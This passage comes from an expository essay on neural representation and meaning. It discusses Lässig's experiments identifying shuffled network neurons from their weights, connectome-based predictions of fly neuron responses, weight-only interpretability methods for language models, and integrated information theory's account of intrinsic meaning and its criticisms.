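$$r_A = \max(0,\; x_1 - 0.5), \qquad r_B = \max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5)$$

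If a cat gives the signals (1, 1) and a bus gives (0, 0), units A and B both respond with 0.5 to cats and 0 to buses. We can tell the units apart by their weights, but not by any recording made with only cats and buses. A dog gives (1, 0), so we can work out from the weights, before any dog appears, that A will respond to a dog and B won't.

The calculation relies on knowing that the first signal stands for fur. Without the names of the inputs, the weights show only that A depends on one signal and B on another. An observer could do without the names only if the pattern of connections were distinctive enough to identify each neuron.

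### Ambiguity as a number

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, proposes a way to measure this. The same string of bits can be a JPEG picture or an MP3 sound, depending on the program that opens it. But a brain state in which someone sees a red square couldn't equally well be an experience of a green triangle, at least if experience depends only on what is inside the brain, as narrow representationalism and integrated information theory hold. Lässig's measure is the representational ambiguity $H(I|R)$, which was 1 bit in the example where "cat" and "dog" could change places. For a single representation $r$ with possible interpretations $i$, the uncertainty is

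$$H(I|R=r) = -\sum_i p(i|r)\,\log_2 p(i|r)$$

and $H(I|R)$ is its average over representations. In an earlier paper, *Consciousness and Unambiguous Representations*, Lässig acknowledges that nobody can compute this without further assumptions, because we can't list every possible interpretation or say how likely each one is.

The earlier paper also shows how relations might reduce ambiguity. If we store a 5×5 picture of a square as a list of 25 numbers, nothing in the list indicates that it is a picture. If we also record which entries are neighbours, arranging them in a grid is no longer arbitrary. Lässig suggests that a network's connections could do something similar, because learning has adjusted them to fit many scenes and they stay in place while the network processes a single scene.

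He also questions why a connection that isn't affecting activity should help determine what someone experiences now, since it represents only a possible interaction. He therefore thinks correlations in activity are a more plausible basis for experience than synapses. This difficulty matters less to an observer who only wants to identify a neuron.

### Ten shuffled neurons

Lässig's experiments use small networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28×28-pixel images. Each network has 784 input neurons (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and 10 output neurons (one per digit). He trained 1,000 networks in the ordinary way and 1,000 with *dropout*, which switches off a random 20% of the hidden neurons during each training step. He left another 1,000 untrained, with their random starting weights.

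Each output neuron has 50 incoming weights, $\mathbf{w}_i$. Lässig shuffled the output neurons and tried to find out which digit each one stood for. He first calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of neurons' weights:

$$G_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_j\rVert}$$

This gives a 10×10 similarity matrix based on weights instead of activity. For example, if a 4 and a 9 look alike, their output neurons might depend on many of the same hidden neurons and so have similar weights.

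Lässig then used two methods to identify the neurons. The first, *geometric matching*, is a form of unpaired matching. He averaged the matrices of five networks whose output order he knew to make a reference matrix. For each of ten test networks, a computer tried all $10!$ orderings (3,628,800) and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from the reference. The second, a *learned decoder*, was a small transformer that he trained on the matrices of 800 networks to identify the neuron in the first row, then tested on 200 other networks.

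| Networks | Geometric matching | Learned decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with dropout | 100% | 75% |
| Trained without dropout | 38% | 25% |
| Untrained | 12% | 10% |
| Chance | 10% | 10% |

The networks trained with and without dropout classified digits almost equally well, so we can't tell from a network's performance how easy its neurons will be to identify. Without dropout, even when the correct ordering fitted best, it fitted only slightly better than many wrong ones. Lässig's explanation is that dropout stops an output neuron from relying on a few hidden neurons, so output neurons for similar digits have to share many inputs, and their weights come to reflect how similar the digits are.

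A low score is also weak evidence of ambiguity. The learned decoder misidentified a quarter of the neurons in dropout networks, although geometric matching identified all of them from the same kind of matrix. The perfect score is not conclusive either, because it comes from only ten test networks. If matching failed in one dropout network in ten, a sample of ten would still give a perfect score about a third of the time.

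The learned decoder identified a neuron substantially less accurately when Lässig gave it only that neuron's similarities to the other nine and hid the similarities among those nine. The size and number of the hidden layers mattered less. A reference matrix made from networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons also worked well for networks with two layers of 25 or a single layer of 100.

He then repeated geometric matching with between two and ten output neurons from the dropout networks. With two, accuracy was inevitably at chance, 50%, because swapping two neurons leaves their similarity matrix unchanged. Accuracy relative to chance then rose steadily, reaching ten times chance with all ten neurons. This measure exaggerates the improvement, because perfect matching is only twice chance with two neurons but ten times chance with ten. Still, perfect accuracy with all ten neurons fits Roads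 and Love's argument that more concepts should make matching easier.

### Finding the pixels

Lässig also shuffled the 784 input neurons and tried to work out how far each one's pixel was from the centre of the image. There were far too many orderings to search, so he used only a learned decoder, which received the similarities between the neurons' outgoing weights. He scored it with $R^2$, the share of the variation in distance that its predictions explained. The score was 0.844 with ordinary training, 0.695 with dropout and about 0 for untrained networks. Dropout made input neurons harder to place even though it had made output neurons easier to identify, and Lässig says the reason is unclear.

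At least four pixels share each distance from the centre, so even perfect predictions of distance would leave at least 2 bits of uncertainty about each pixel's location.

The decoder may also have used a fairly simple clue. MNIST digits are in the middle of the image, so many pixels near the edge are blank in every picture. Training doesn't change the weights from a pixel that is always blank, because those weights never affect the output. The decoder could therefore have learned to recognise some outer pixels by their unchanged random weights.

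To compare the results for digits and pixels, Lässig calculated an *ambiguity reduction score*:

$$\text{ARS} = 1 - \frac{H(I|R,C)}{H_{\max}}$$

$C$ is the *context*, meaning the method's assumptions, such as that the neurons stand for digits. $H_{\max}$ is the uncertainty before looking at the weights, which for digits is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. The score works as intended for digits. Accuracy of 100% gives a score of 1, and 38% guarantees at least 0.122.

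The score doesn't work for distance. The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the unit of measurement, so the ratio does too. Lässig measured distances in standard deviations and reported a score of 0.654 for an $R^2$ of 0.844. The standard deviation is about 4 pixels, so we can recalculate the score in other units, keeping his assumption that distances and errors follow normal distributions:

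| Unit of distance | $H_{\max}$ (bits) | Uncertainty removed (bits) | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 2.05 | 1.34 | 0.65 |
| One pixel | 4.04 | 1.34 | 0.33 |
| Width of the image | −0.77 | 1.34 | −1.7 |

The decoder removes 1.34 bits of uncertainty whichever unit we choose, which makes that figure meaningful, unlike Lässig's claim that uncertainty fell by at least 65.4%.

### Where the digits' names come from

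The five networks with a known output order are a labelled reference system. If Lässig had swapped the names "3" and "8" in all five, the best match would have been just as good, but every neuron for 3 would have been called "8". He also used labels earlier, when he trained all the networks on images that people had sorted by digit.

Like other unpaired matching, geometric matching returns an answer whether or not the two systems represent the same things, so using it also requires assuming that the ten neurons stand for digits. Lässig accepts that he measured $H(I|R,C)$, not $H(I|R)$, but argues that the weights can reveal the context too. He trained another decoder to classify networks by whether they had learned from MNIST or from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. It was right for 99.8% of dropout networks and 84.3% of the others. But this decoder had only two options and had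 learned from labelled examples of both. Lässig suggests that a universal decoder, trained on many kinds of network, might infer the context. That decoder would have more options, but they would still come from the labelled networks used to train it.

One objection is that these decoders give the weights a meaning from outside, as a JPEG program does for a string of bits. Lässig replies that his decoders "discover structure rather than impose it", because they find the same relations in many separately trained networks. He seems right about the relations, since nobody had to agree that neurons for similar digits should have similar weights, as people did with the JPEG format. But the relations alone don't provide the name "4".

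In the earlier paper, he adds that using a decoder to detect an unambiguous representation doesn't mean the representation needs a decoder to be unambiguous. That is fair, but the experiments provide evidence mainly about how an observer could find out what a neuron stands for.

### Predicting what a fly's neurons respond to

A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. A fruit fly has two optic lobes, which process signals from the eyes and contain about 40,000 neurons each. Researchers had recorded the visual responses of fewer than a fifth of the more than 200 cell types in an optic lobe when Seung (2024) analysed its wiring in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*.

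Nobody had reported recordings from a group of three types called Dm3. Seung predicted their responses from their connections to Tm1 cells, which were better understood. There is one Tm1 cell for each of the hexagonal "pixels" of the fly's eye, and recordings had shown that its *receptive field*, the part of the scene it responds to, is about one pixel wide. If a Dm3 cell adds up its inputs, its own receptive field should be approximately

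$$\text{RF}_{\text{Dm3}} \approx \sum_i n_i\,\text{RF}_i$$

where $n_i$ is the number of synapses it receives from Tm1 cell $i$. The predicted fields were about four times as long as they were wide, and each of the three types pointed in a different direction. Seung therefore predicted that each type responds best to lines or edges at a particular angle.

Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, report that recordings from living flies later verified the Dm3 prediction. They cite Currier and Clandinin's *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (2025) for this. Seung had published the prediction before the recordings appeared, so the agreement is stronger evidence than a match with existing results. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* also reports cells organised by preferred angle, but its evidence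 comes from a simulation.

Seung didn't need anyone to show lines at different angles to a fly, but he did need Tm1 as a reference point. Without it, he could have learned from the wiring diagram that each Dm3 cell receives input from a row of other cells, but not that the row corresponds to a line in the visual scene.

The wiring also left some questions open. A cell type called LC10e receives input from two types that Seung predicted would prefer different angles. If either input alone can activate LC10e, it responds to lines at either angle, but if it needs both, it may detect corners. The answer depends partly on the cell's threshold, which the diagram doesn't show. Seung faced a similar choice with LC15, which receives input from cells that prefer three different angles, but existing recordings showed that it responds to bars at any angle.

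Wiring can also suggest tests that an experimenter might not think to run. Kyllmann and Keesey describe LT52, a cell type in the fly's visual system that researchers first identified in a connectome. Tracing its inputs revealed a route of only three synapses from sensors in the front legs. Recordings then showed that the cells responded more strongly to the fly's own movements than to the visual stimuli tested. An experimenter who used only visual stimuli might have concluded that they were visual cells that responded weakly.

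### Adding a task to the wiring

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to fill in what a wiring diagram leaves out by assuming what the circuit is for. They simulated the fly's motion pathways with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. In simplified form, the voltage $V_i$ of each neuron follows

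$$\tau\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V^{\text{rest}} + \sum_j s\,\alpha\,N_{ij}\,\max(0,V_j) + e_i$$

The connectome gives $N_{ij}$, the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. Gene expression data give $s$, which is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition. The input from the eye is $e_i$. The researchers didn't know how quickly each type of neuron responds ($\tau$), its resting voltage ($V^{\text{rest}}$), or the strength of a single synapse ($\alpha$). Neurons of the same type shared these values, so there were only 734 unknowns.

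The researchers set the model's unknown numbers by training it to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity. They trained 50 versions and compared the predictions of the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Some fly neurons respond mainly to increases in light and others mainly to decreases. The median prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The models also correctly predicted that neurons called T4 and T5 respond to particular directions of motion, while the neurons that supply their main input don't. They made some mistakes, such as predicting the wrong light preference for a cell type called Tm4 in one test.

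Accurate predictions required both the detailed wiring and training on the task. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the model still predicted the cells' light preferences well but directions of motion poorly. Models trained on the task also made poor predictions when they included only which cell types connect, and not the connections between individual neurons.

Even with both, the researchers found more than one solution. In some of the 50 models, a subtype called T4c responded to upward motion, as the real neuron does, while in others it responded to downward motion or to no particular direction. The average task errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so performance hardly distinguished them. The upward and downward groups also differed in the light preferences of two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9. Selecting the models that match the real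 T4c neuron gives the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9 too, so recording one neuron can help establish what others respond to.

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the method works better when each neuron has few connections, because the network then has fewer ways to perform a task. They tested this on artificial networks that classify digits, treating one network as the brain and trying to reproduce its activity from its connections and task. The typical correlation between real and predicted responses was 0.85 when the network had 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 when it had 80%. When they also used a rough measure of each connection's strength, the correlation was above 0.9 in every case.

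The task is a label, because the researchers knew that these pathways detect motion and supplied the correct motion for each training clip. It would be much harder to know which task to assume for a neuron deep in a human brain. There is also no connectome of a whole human brain, and Kyllmann and Keesey say that even a mouse's would fill the storage of about a million laptops.

Even a complete connectome would leave out some of what determines how a circuit works. Kyllmann and Keesey call the wiring "necessary but rarely sufficient" for understanding a circuit. Synapse counts only approximate the strength of a connection, and most wiring diagrams omit electrical connections between neurons. The same circuit can also perform different computations depending on the brain's chemical state.

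### Reading a language model's weights

Artificial networks avoid these problems because a researcher can read every weight exactly, but the weights of an ordinary language model are still very hard to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains models in which nearly all the weights are zero, and finds that they perform particular tasks with simpler circuits. These models are extremely inefficient, though, and are unlikely to match the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) proposes a short explanation of when each weight should be active, but it uses data to generate and test the explanations.

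Other researchers have tried to avoid using data. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits the weight matrices of CLIP, the model trained on captioned pictures, into separate directions without giving the model any pictures. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model another network's weights as text but doesn't let it run the network. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats this with Claude. As with the models that describe autoencoder latents, any names would come from what the language model had already learned.

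Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, describe a method called WeightLens that needs neither a describing model nor a collection of texts. It uses a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what one part of a language model does to its input instead of rebuilding activations. Each feature again has an encoder vector $\mathbf{e}$ and a decoder vector $\mathbf{d}$. In the basic version, an earlier feature with activation $a$ contributes

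$$a\,(\mathbf{d}_{\text{earlier}}\cdot\mathbf{e}_{\text{later}})$$

to a later one. The part in brackets is the same for every input, so it can be calculated from the weights alone. WeightLens describes a feature in four steps:

1. It compares the encoder vector with the model's vector for every token and keeps those with exceptionally high scores.
2. It finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds the tokens that describe them.
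3. It runs the model on the candidate tokens and discards any that don't activate the feature.
4. It can also add tokens that the feature makes the model more likely to produce.

The third step requires running the model, but only to check tokens that the weights have already suggested. Training the transcoder also requires collecting activations while the model processes text. The words come from the model's printed vocabulary, as they do with the Jacobian lens, but here tokens are anchors at both the input and the output.

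Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that, for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, the descriptions are at least as good as those from existing methods. The method can't describe features that depend on context, such as one that responds when a text refers back to something it has already mentioned. No list of tokens would capture that, because almost any word can refer to something mentioned earlier. The weights still determine how such a feature responds to every possible text, but finding its response to a given text amounts to running the model on it.

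## Could meaning lie wholly inside the system?

A woman asleep in a dark room dreams that a cat has jumped onto her bed. No cat is there, but in the dream it seems as much a cat as any she sees when awake, and she may not realise that she is dreaming. Her state therefore seems to be about a cat whatever is going on around her.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, imagine a woman, Alice, who sees her house on fire and worries about her cat. They argue that the experience already means something to Alice, however an observer might interpret her brain activity. By contrast, we can tell the time from a tree's shadow, but the shadow means nothing to the tree. If they are right about Alice, Buzsáki's complaint that firing is meaningful only for the scientist doesn't apply to conscious states. Someone with only a recording of such a state might still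 be unable to tell what it means, but there would be a meaning to discover.

The argument from dreams can't settle whether meaning lies wholly inside the system, because every dreamer has a past. A dream about a cat doesn't need a cat at the time, but it may depend on cats that the dreamer met earlier. Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, argue that meaning is internal, but they also point out that we dream of the same kinds of thing that we experience when awake. They explain this by arguing that the same connections produce both, and that evolution and learning have adapted those connections to the world. A supporter of teleosemantics could say that this history makes the dream about a cat. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi hold that history matters only indirectly. It explains how the brain came to have its connections, but the connections and the present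 state then determine the meaning.

### Narrow representationalism

Representationalists about experience hold that what an experience is like goes together with what it represents. David Chalmers defended a "nonreductive, narrow, and Fregean" version of this view in *The Representational Character of Experience* (2004). It is narrow because the content that goes with an experience depends only on what is inside the person, so the woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth share it. It is nonreductive because Chalmers doesn't try to explain consciousness as a kind of representation describable without mentioning consciousness.

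"Fregean" refers to the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who distinguished what a phrase refers to from how the phrase presents it. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they present it differently. Similarly, an experience might present an animal roughly as "whatever normally causes experiences like this one in me". For the woman on Earth, that is a cat, and for her double it is one of the other animals. The two experiences present their animals in the same way, but we would have to look at the women's surroundings to find out which animals they are.

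So even on this view, only part of the content lies inside the system. Using the phrase "experiences like this one" also assumes we know what makes two experiences alike.

### Experiences placed by their neighbours

Fink, Kob and Lyre address that question in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness* (2021). On their view, which they call *neurophenomenal structuralism*, we identify an experience by its similarities to other experiences and its differences from them. If a brain state is the basis of an experience and doesn't just accompany it, that state should have corresponding relations to other brain states.

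This resembles Churchland's theory, except that it compares experiences as well as activity patterns. It is also holistic, as Fink and colleagues accept, so what it is like to see a cat would depend on the rest of a person's possible experiences. An inverted spectrum that preserved every similarity would make no difference, because only similarities identify an experience. Newman's objection threatens this view too, unless something limits which relations count. To answer it, Lyre relies on relations in space and time among brain events, which is close to Newman's own suggestion of causal proximity.

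Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, object that the arrangement of a neural population's activity patterns isn't enough to determine what a person experiences, because the dimensions of its activation space depend on the computation the population takes part in. For example, the activity patterns for cats, dogs and cars might be arranged identically in two populations, while later neurons use one axis in the first population and ignore it in the second. This is a version of Fodor and Lepore's complaint that the axes need meanings too, but Paßler and Doerig look for those meanings in the surrounding circuit.

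### The cause–effect structure of a single state

Supporters of *integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, begin with properties that they think every experience has, such as being unified and being composed of related parts. They then look for physical systems with corresponding causal properties. They identify what an experience is like with the *cause–effect structure* of the system in its present state. They also hold that "the feeling is the meaning", as Zaeemzadeh and Tononi put it, so they identify what the experience means with that same structure.

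To find this structure, a researcher needs to know how likely each possible state of the units is to follow each other state. She doesn't need to know what any unit stands for. In outline, she does the following:

1. She looks for the group of units that holds together best as a cause of its own states. For each group, she calculates how much information about its own past and future states it would lose if she cut it into parts at its weakest point. A group that would lose more than any group it overlaps with is a *complex*, and only a complex has experiences.
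2. She takes each subset of the complex and asks which earlier state its present state points back to, and which later state it makes more likely. If cutting up the subset would lose some of this information, the subset counts. Together with its cause and its effect, it forms a *distinction*.
3. She looks for distinctions whose causes or effects involve the same units in the same state. Each such overlap is a *relation*.

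Every distinction and relation has a number, $\varphi$, for how much would be lost by cutting it. The sum is supposed to measure the amount of experience, while the particular distinctions and relations determine what the experience is like:

$$\Phi = \sum_{\text{distinctions}} \varphi_d \;+\; \sum_{\text{relations}} \varphi_r$$

Suppose unit C turns on only if units F and P were both on a moment earlier, and C helps keep F on. If C is on now, its cause is "F and P on" and its effect is "F on". If P also helps keep F on, then P's distinction has the same effect as C's, and a relation binds the two. We might think of F as fur and P as purring, but those names don't affect the calculation.

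A cause–effect structure belongs to a single state, whereas a similarity matrix compares a state with other states. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi illustrate the difference with two people whose states correspond perfectly, except that whenever one means "gnat" the other thinks "tang". We might rotate one person's space of meanings onto the other's, but their cause–effect structures would still differ. So if the theory is true, it removes an ambiguity that unpaired matching can't.

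### B1 and B2

Mayner and colleagues built two small simulated systems to illustrate this. Each has 13 units, which can be on or off, and eight external inputs. Units A to H form a row and copy the inputs. Above them, four detectors, I to L, each receive signals from five neighbouring units in the row. Unit M, at the top, turns on if any detector is on. Neighbours in the row are also connected to each other, M sends signals back down, and each unit connects to itself.

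The two systems, B1 and B2, differ only in which patterns turn on their detectors. B1 detects "segments", which are two or three neighbouring units that are on, with units that are off around them. B2 detects "centred odd" patterns, in which one or three units in the middle are on:

| Pattern in a detector's five units | B1's detector | B2's detector |
|---|---|---|
| 01110 | On | On |
| 01100 | Off → on | Off |
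| 00110 | Off → on | Off |
| 00100 | Off | Off → on |

An arrow marks a pattern that turns on the detector in only one of the two systems.

When the input contains 01110, the same units turn on in both systems, including detector I and unit M. But Mayner and colleagues calculated different cause–effect structures for the two systems, especially for the parts that involve I and M. Roughly, this is because I's activity implies different things about the five units below it, A to E. In both systems, it implies that C was probably on and that A and E were probably off. In B1, at least one of B and D was probably on too, while in B2, B and D were probably in the same state. Mayner and colleagues conclude that the input means a segment to B1 and a centred odd pattern to B2, and that an activity pattern has no meaning in itself.

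Suppose one system's detector responds to anything furry and another's to anything that purrs. A cat might produce the same activity in both, but on this theory the two systems would have different experiences because they would respond differently to a dog, which is furry but doesn't purr, even if neither ever meets one. Lässig's doubt about whether unused connections matter to present experience applies here too. Supporters can reply that a unit's being on means little without the alternatives it rules out.

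The researchers, who designed the detectors, supplied the words "segment" and "centred odd". Someone who knew only how the units affect one another could discover that the two structures differ and describe which patterns activate I. But she would be describing relations among units, and would need to know more to say that the inputs formed a line or a cat's tail.

### Dreaming and perceiving

Mayner and colleagues also disconnected B1 from its inputs, as a simple model of dreaming. With every unit off, they still found 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations, for a total $\Phi$ of 404.44. A unit that is off can contribute to the structure because being off also has causes and effects. On this theory, a dreamt cat and a seen cat can have exactly the same meaning if the brain is in the same state with the same causal powers.

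What differs is how the state came about. Let $p$ be the probability that a group of units is in its present state $m$ given the stimulus $x$, and let $q$ be the average of that probability over all possible stimuli. If the stimulus makes the state more likely, its *triggering coefficient* is

$$t(x,m) = \frac{\log_2(p/q)}{\log_2(1/q)}$$

and otherwise it is 0. Suppose that the cat pattern has an 80% chance of occurring when a cat is in view and a 10% chance on average. The coefficient is then $3/3.32$, or about 0.90. If the woman is dreaming and her senses have no effect on the pattern, $p$ equals $q$ and the coefficient is 0.

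In B1, the input 01110011 gave unit M a coefficient of 0.83. Judging by the figures, this input raised M's chance of being on from an average of about 44% to about 87%. Multiplying each part of the cause–effect structure by its coefficient gives the *perceptual structure*, the portion due to the stimulus.

The coefficient treats all possible stimuli as equally likely, so unlike mutual information, it doesn't change if an experimenter shows cats more often, but it does depend on which stimuli she counts as possible. It measures only how a state arose, and under this theory a low coefficient doesn't make the state less meaningful.

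### The same meaning with nothing to refer to

A state can also have a stimulus as its cause without referring to anything. Mayner and colleagues showed this by giving B1 the pattern 01110 in three environments:

| Environment | What produces 01110 | Does B1's state refer to a three-unit source? |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | A source that turns on three neighbouring inputs together | Yes |
| E1b | Two sources that each turn on a pair of inputs, when the pairs happen to overlap | No, because there is no such source |
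| E3 | Random noise | No, because there is no source of any pattern |

B1 responds the same way each time, so its cause–effect structure is the same and, on this theory, its meaning is too. Something in the environment corresponds to that meaning only in E1. Mayner and colleagues add that a system able to act on its surroundings might learn to tell a real three-unit source from two overlapping pairs. This fits Buzsáki's proposal that the brain gets its second source of evidence by acting.

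Similarly, the person who mistakes a fox for a cat could have an experience with the same meaning as if a cat were there. Her mistake would lie in how the experience relates to the garden. The theory can therefore allow for error without a history of selection, but it does so by separating a state's meaning from what the state refers to. On Millikan's theory, by contrast, a state's content is the condition that must hold for the state to be true.

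### How well a system matches its world

If meanings don't have to refer to anything, why do most of ours seem to fit the world so well? Mayner and colleagues attribute the fit to evolution, development and learning, which have adapted the brain's connections. They propose measuring a system's fit by comparing its responses to its environment with its responses to noise.

They first calculate a sequence's *perceptual differentiation*, $D$, which is high if the stimuli trigger rich structures that differ from one another. A distinction or relation that occurs several times counts only once, at its highest value. Suppose the first stimulus triggers parts $a$ and $b$ with values of 3 and 2, and the second triggers $b$ and $c$ with values of 4 and 1. Then $D$ is $3+4+1=8$. *Matching* is the average amount by which the environment beats random stimuli:

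$$\text{matching} = \max\;\mathbb{E}\left[D(\text{environment}) - D(\text{noise})\right]$$

The maximum is over unbroken stretches of the sequence. Without it, the measure would fail for very long sequences, because random stimuli would eventually include every possible pattern.

In 32 trials of four stimuli each, B1 matched an environment full of segments better than one full of centred odd patterns, and B2 did the reverse. This was likely, since the researchers had designed each system for one of the environments. The result shows that the measure can detect a good fit, but it isn't evidence that brains acquire meanings in this way. Matching also doesn't show whether any single experience is accurate, since an environment could score well overall even if some of the segments B1 detected in it were coincidences.

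For real brains, Mayner and colleagues suggest measuring how varied the activity is. In an earlier brain-scanning study by the same group, people's cortical activity was more varied when they watched a film than when they watched television static, and more varied when the film's scenes were in order than when they were scrambled. The researchers suggest a similar method could help us find out what is meaningful to an unfamiliar species without deciding in advance what to look for. If a film of cats produced unusually varied activity in such an animal, we would learn that the film was very meaningful to the animal, but not that it meant "cat".

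### Too many subsets to compute

Even B1 was too large for Mayner and colleagues to analyse completely. Its thirteen units have 8,191 subsets, and a full analysis compares many possible causes, effects and ways of cutting up each one. They therefore selected the subsets they expected to matter, such as unbroken stretches of the row, and considered only causes and effects among directly connected units. They also calculated relations among no more than three distinctions at a time, because 115 distinctions form about $4\times10^{34}$ groups that might share an overlap. The figures for B1's dream therefore describe a sample of its structure.

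They also assumed that each system was part of a complex, without checking every state. If a system isn't part of a complex, then on this theory it has no experience for its structure to describe. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) has since revised the measure for identifying a complex to require both that a system has a range of possible states and that it makes one of them more likely.

The difficulty grows quickly with size. A complex of 300 units would have about $2\times10^{90}$ subsets, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

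### Is a feeling the same as a meaning?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what a mental state is like from what it represents. Seeing a peach has both aspects, but it is less clear that believing there is a peach on the counter feels like anything, or that every feeling represents something. If a state can have one aspect without the other, a complete account of what the dream is like might leave out what it is about. The woman might dream of her own cat, and someone else might have a dream that feels exactly the same but is about a different cat, so nothing in the feeling would determine which cat each dream was about.

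Mayner and colleagues largely accept this, since they say a meaning needn't refer to anything. Their theory is best understood as an account of what a state means for the system itself, and it leaves open what connects that meaning to cats.

The theory also denies meaning to states that most neuroscientists would say have content. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi note that researchers can decode sensory, motor and even emotional variables from the cerebellum, although people can lose the cerebellum without much change in their experience. They conclude that its activity means nothing to the person. They say the same of circuits that regulate blood pressure and of digital computers, so the "spider" state in Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have no meaning for the model. To explain how these states guide behaviour, researchers will probably need another notion of content.

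### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published an objection that applies to any theory that identifies experience with causal structure. In a recurrent network, units feed back to one another, so the state at each step depends on the previous state:

$$h_t = f(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t)$$

If the network runs for three steps, an engineer can build another with three layers, each of which does one step's calculation and passes on the result. The second network gives the same outputs as the first, but none of its units affects itself or an earlier layer. According to integrated information theory, the first network could be conscious but the second couldn't.

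Yet both networks would label the same pictures "cat" and describe their dreams in the same words, so their reports couldn't show that one had experiences and the other didn't. On this theory, the second network has no contents of its own, though the two might well share some if content depends on a state's effects.

Supporters accept that systems with the same function can differ in this way. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that the theory is about what a physical system can do to itself, so a simulation of a brain on an ordinary serial computer wouldn't have the brain's cause–effect structure. Supporters reply that we should first test the theory on people, whose reports we have reason to trust, and only then apply it to other systems.

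In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) predict that a change in the brain's connections should change experience even if activity and behaviour remain comparable, and they say that failing to find this would count against the theory. For example, if neurons for two nearby parts of the visual field became more strongly connected, the distance between those parts should look different. They also predict that silencing neurons but leaving them able to fire should have a different effect on how extended space looks than making them unable to fire, although the neurons would be inactive in both cases.

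These predictions are unusually specific, but they don't fully answer the objection. Researchers would learn about the change in experience from what the person said or did, so some behaviour would have to differ too. A critic could then say that the change in connections had altered a function, namely how the person judges distance. A positive result would still support the theory's account of human experience, but it wouldn't show that a network with the same function and a different structure lacks experience.

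### Disputed starting points

The whole theory depends on its *axioms*, the properties that its supporters take every experience to have. According to one axiom, *exclusion*, an experience has a definite content, and no experience with slightly more or less content occurs alongside it in the same system. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, are sympathetic to the theory and think exclusion is a reasonable assumption, but they say it isn't obvious from introspection. Exclusion is why the theory holds that only the most integrated group of units can be conscious, and not every group that overlaps with it.

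Hedda Hassel Mørch argued in 2019 that exclusion conflicts with another axiom, *intrinsicality*, which says that an experience exists for itself. Suppose engineers connected the woman's brain to a machine so closely that the two together formed a better-integrated system. Her brain would no longer count as a complex, even if nothing inside it had changed. Barrett and colleagues reply that intrinsicality requires only that an experience not depend on an observer's point of view, and that outside matter can affect an experience without making it depend on one. Their reply may remove the contradiction, but it means that whether a state has its own meaning can depend on something outside the system.

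Barrett and colleagues also raise a more technical difficulty. The theory's formulas require the probability of a system's next state given only its present state. In a brain, the next state usually also depends on earlier ones, at least under the usual ways of dividing the brain into units and moments. When it does, the formulas have no unique answer. Even if researchers fixed this problem, they would still have to show that no other formulas fit the axioms equally well.

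### What a structure for "cat" would need

Nobody has calculated the cause–effect structure of any state of a real physical system, including a brain state about a cat. Barrett and colleagues emphasise that researchers have measured only proxies. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse. It is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness. This finding fits integrated information theory and some of its rivals. The index shows at most whether someone is conscious, not what she is thinking about.

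Supporters have made more progress with the experience of space. In a grid of connected units, any unbroken group forms a distinction, because cutting it would break a connection, but a group with a gap doesn't. The ways these groups overlap correspond to the ways regions of the visual field overlap, so the theory can explain why a grid might produce an experience of extended space. Barrett and colleagues count this as a notable achievement, and the explanation doesn't require calculating $\Phi$. Oddly, it also implies that a large grid of inactive logic gates would have an experience, although Barrett and colleagues argue that it would be a very simple one of empty, unchanging space.

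Objects are harder to account for. Grasso and colleagues propose that experiencing an object combines a *configuration*, a particular arrangement of features, with a *concept*, which groups that arrangement with alternatives. A reader sees a mark as an S because she has learned to group it with other ways of writing the letter. Seeing a cat would combine this arrangement of ears, fur and tail with a concept that also covers other cats. B1 contains a miniature version of this idea, since each detector responds to an arrangement and unit M responds if any detector does. Grasso and colleagues expect that damage to high-level visual areas could impair the experience of an object as such while sparing its features. They describe their account as still under development.

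A researcher who somehow calculated the structure of the woman's dream would have a list of distinctions and relations among neurons. To recognise it as the structure of a cat experience, she would need to know what such experiences are like and how they are structured. She might rely on introspection or on what the woman said when she woke up. Grasso and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's claims about experience need checking against experience itself, which is hard to access. The researcher could do the calculation without labelled pictures, but the word "cat" would still have to come from someone who already knew what seeing a cat was like.
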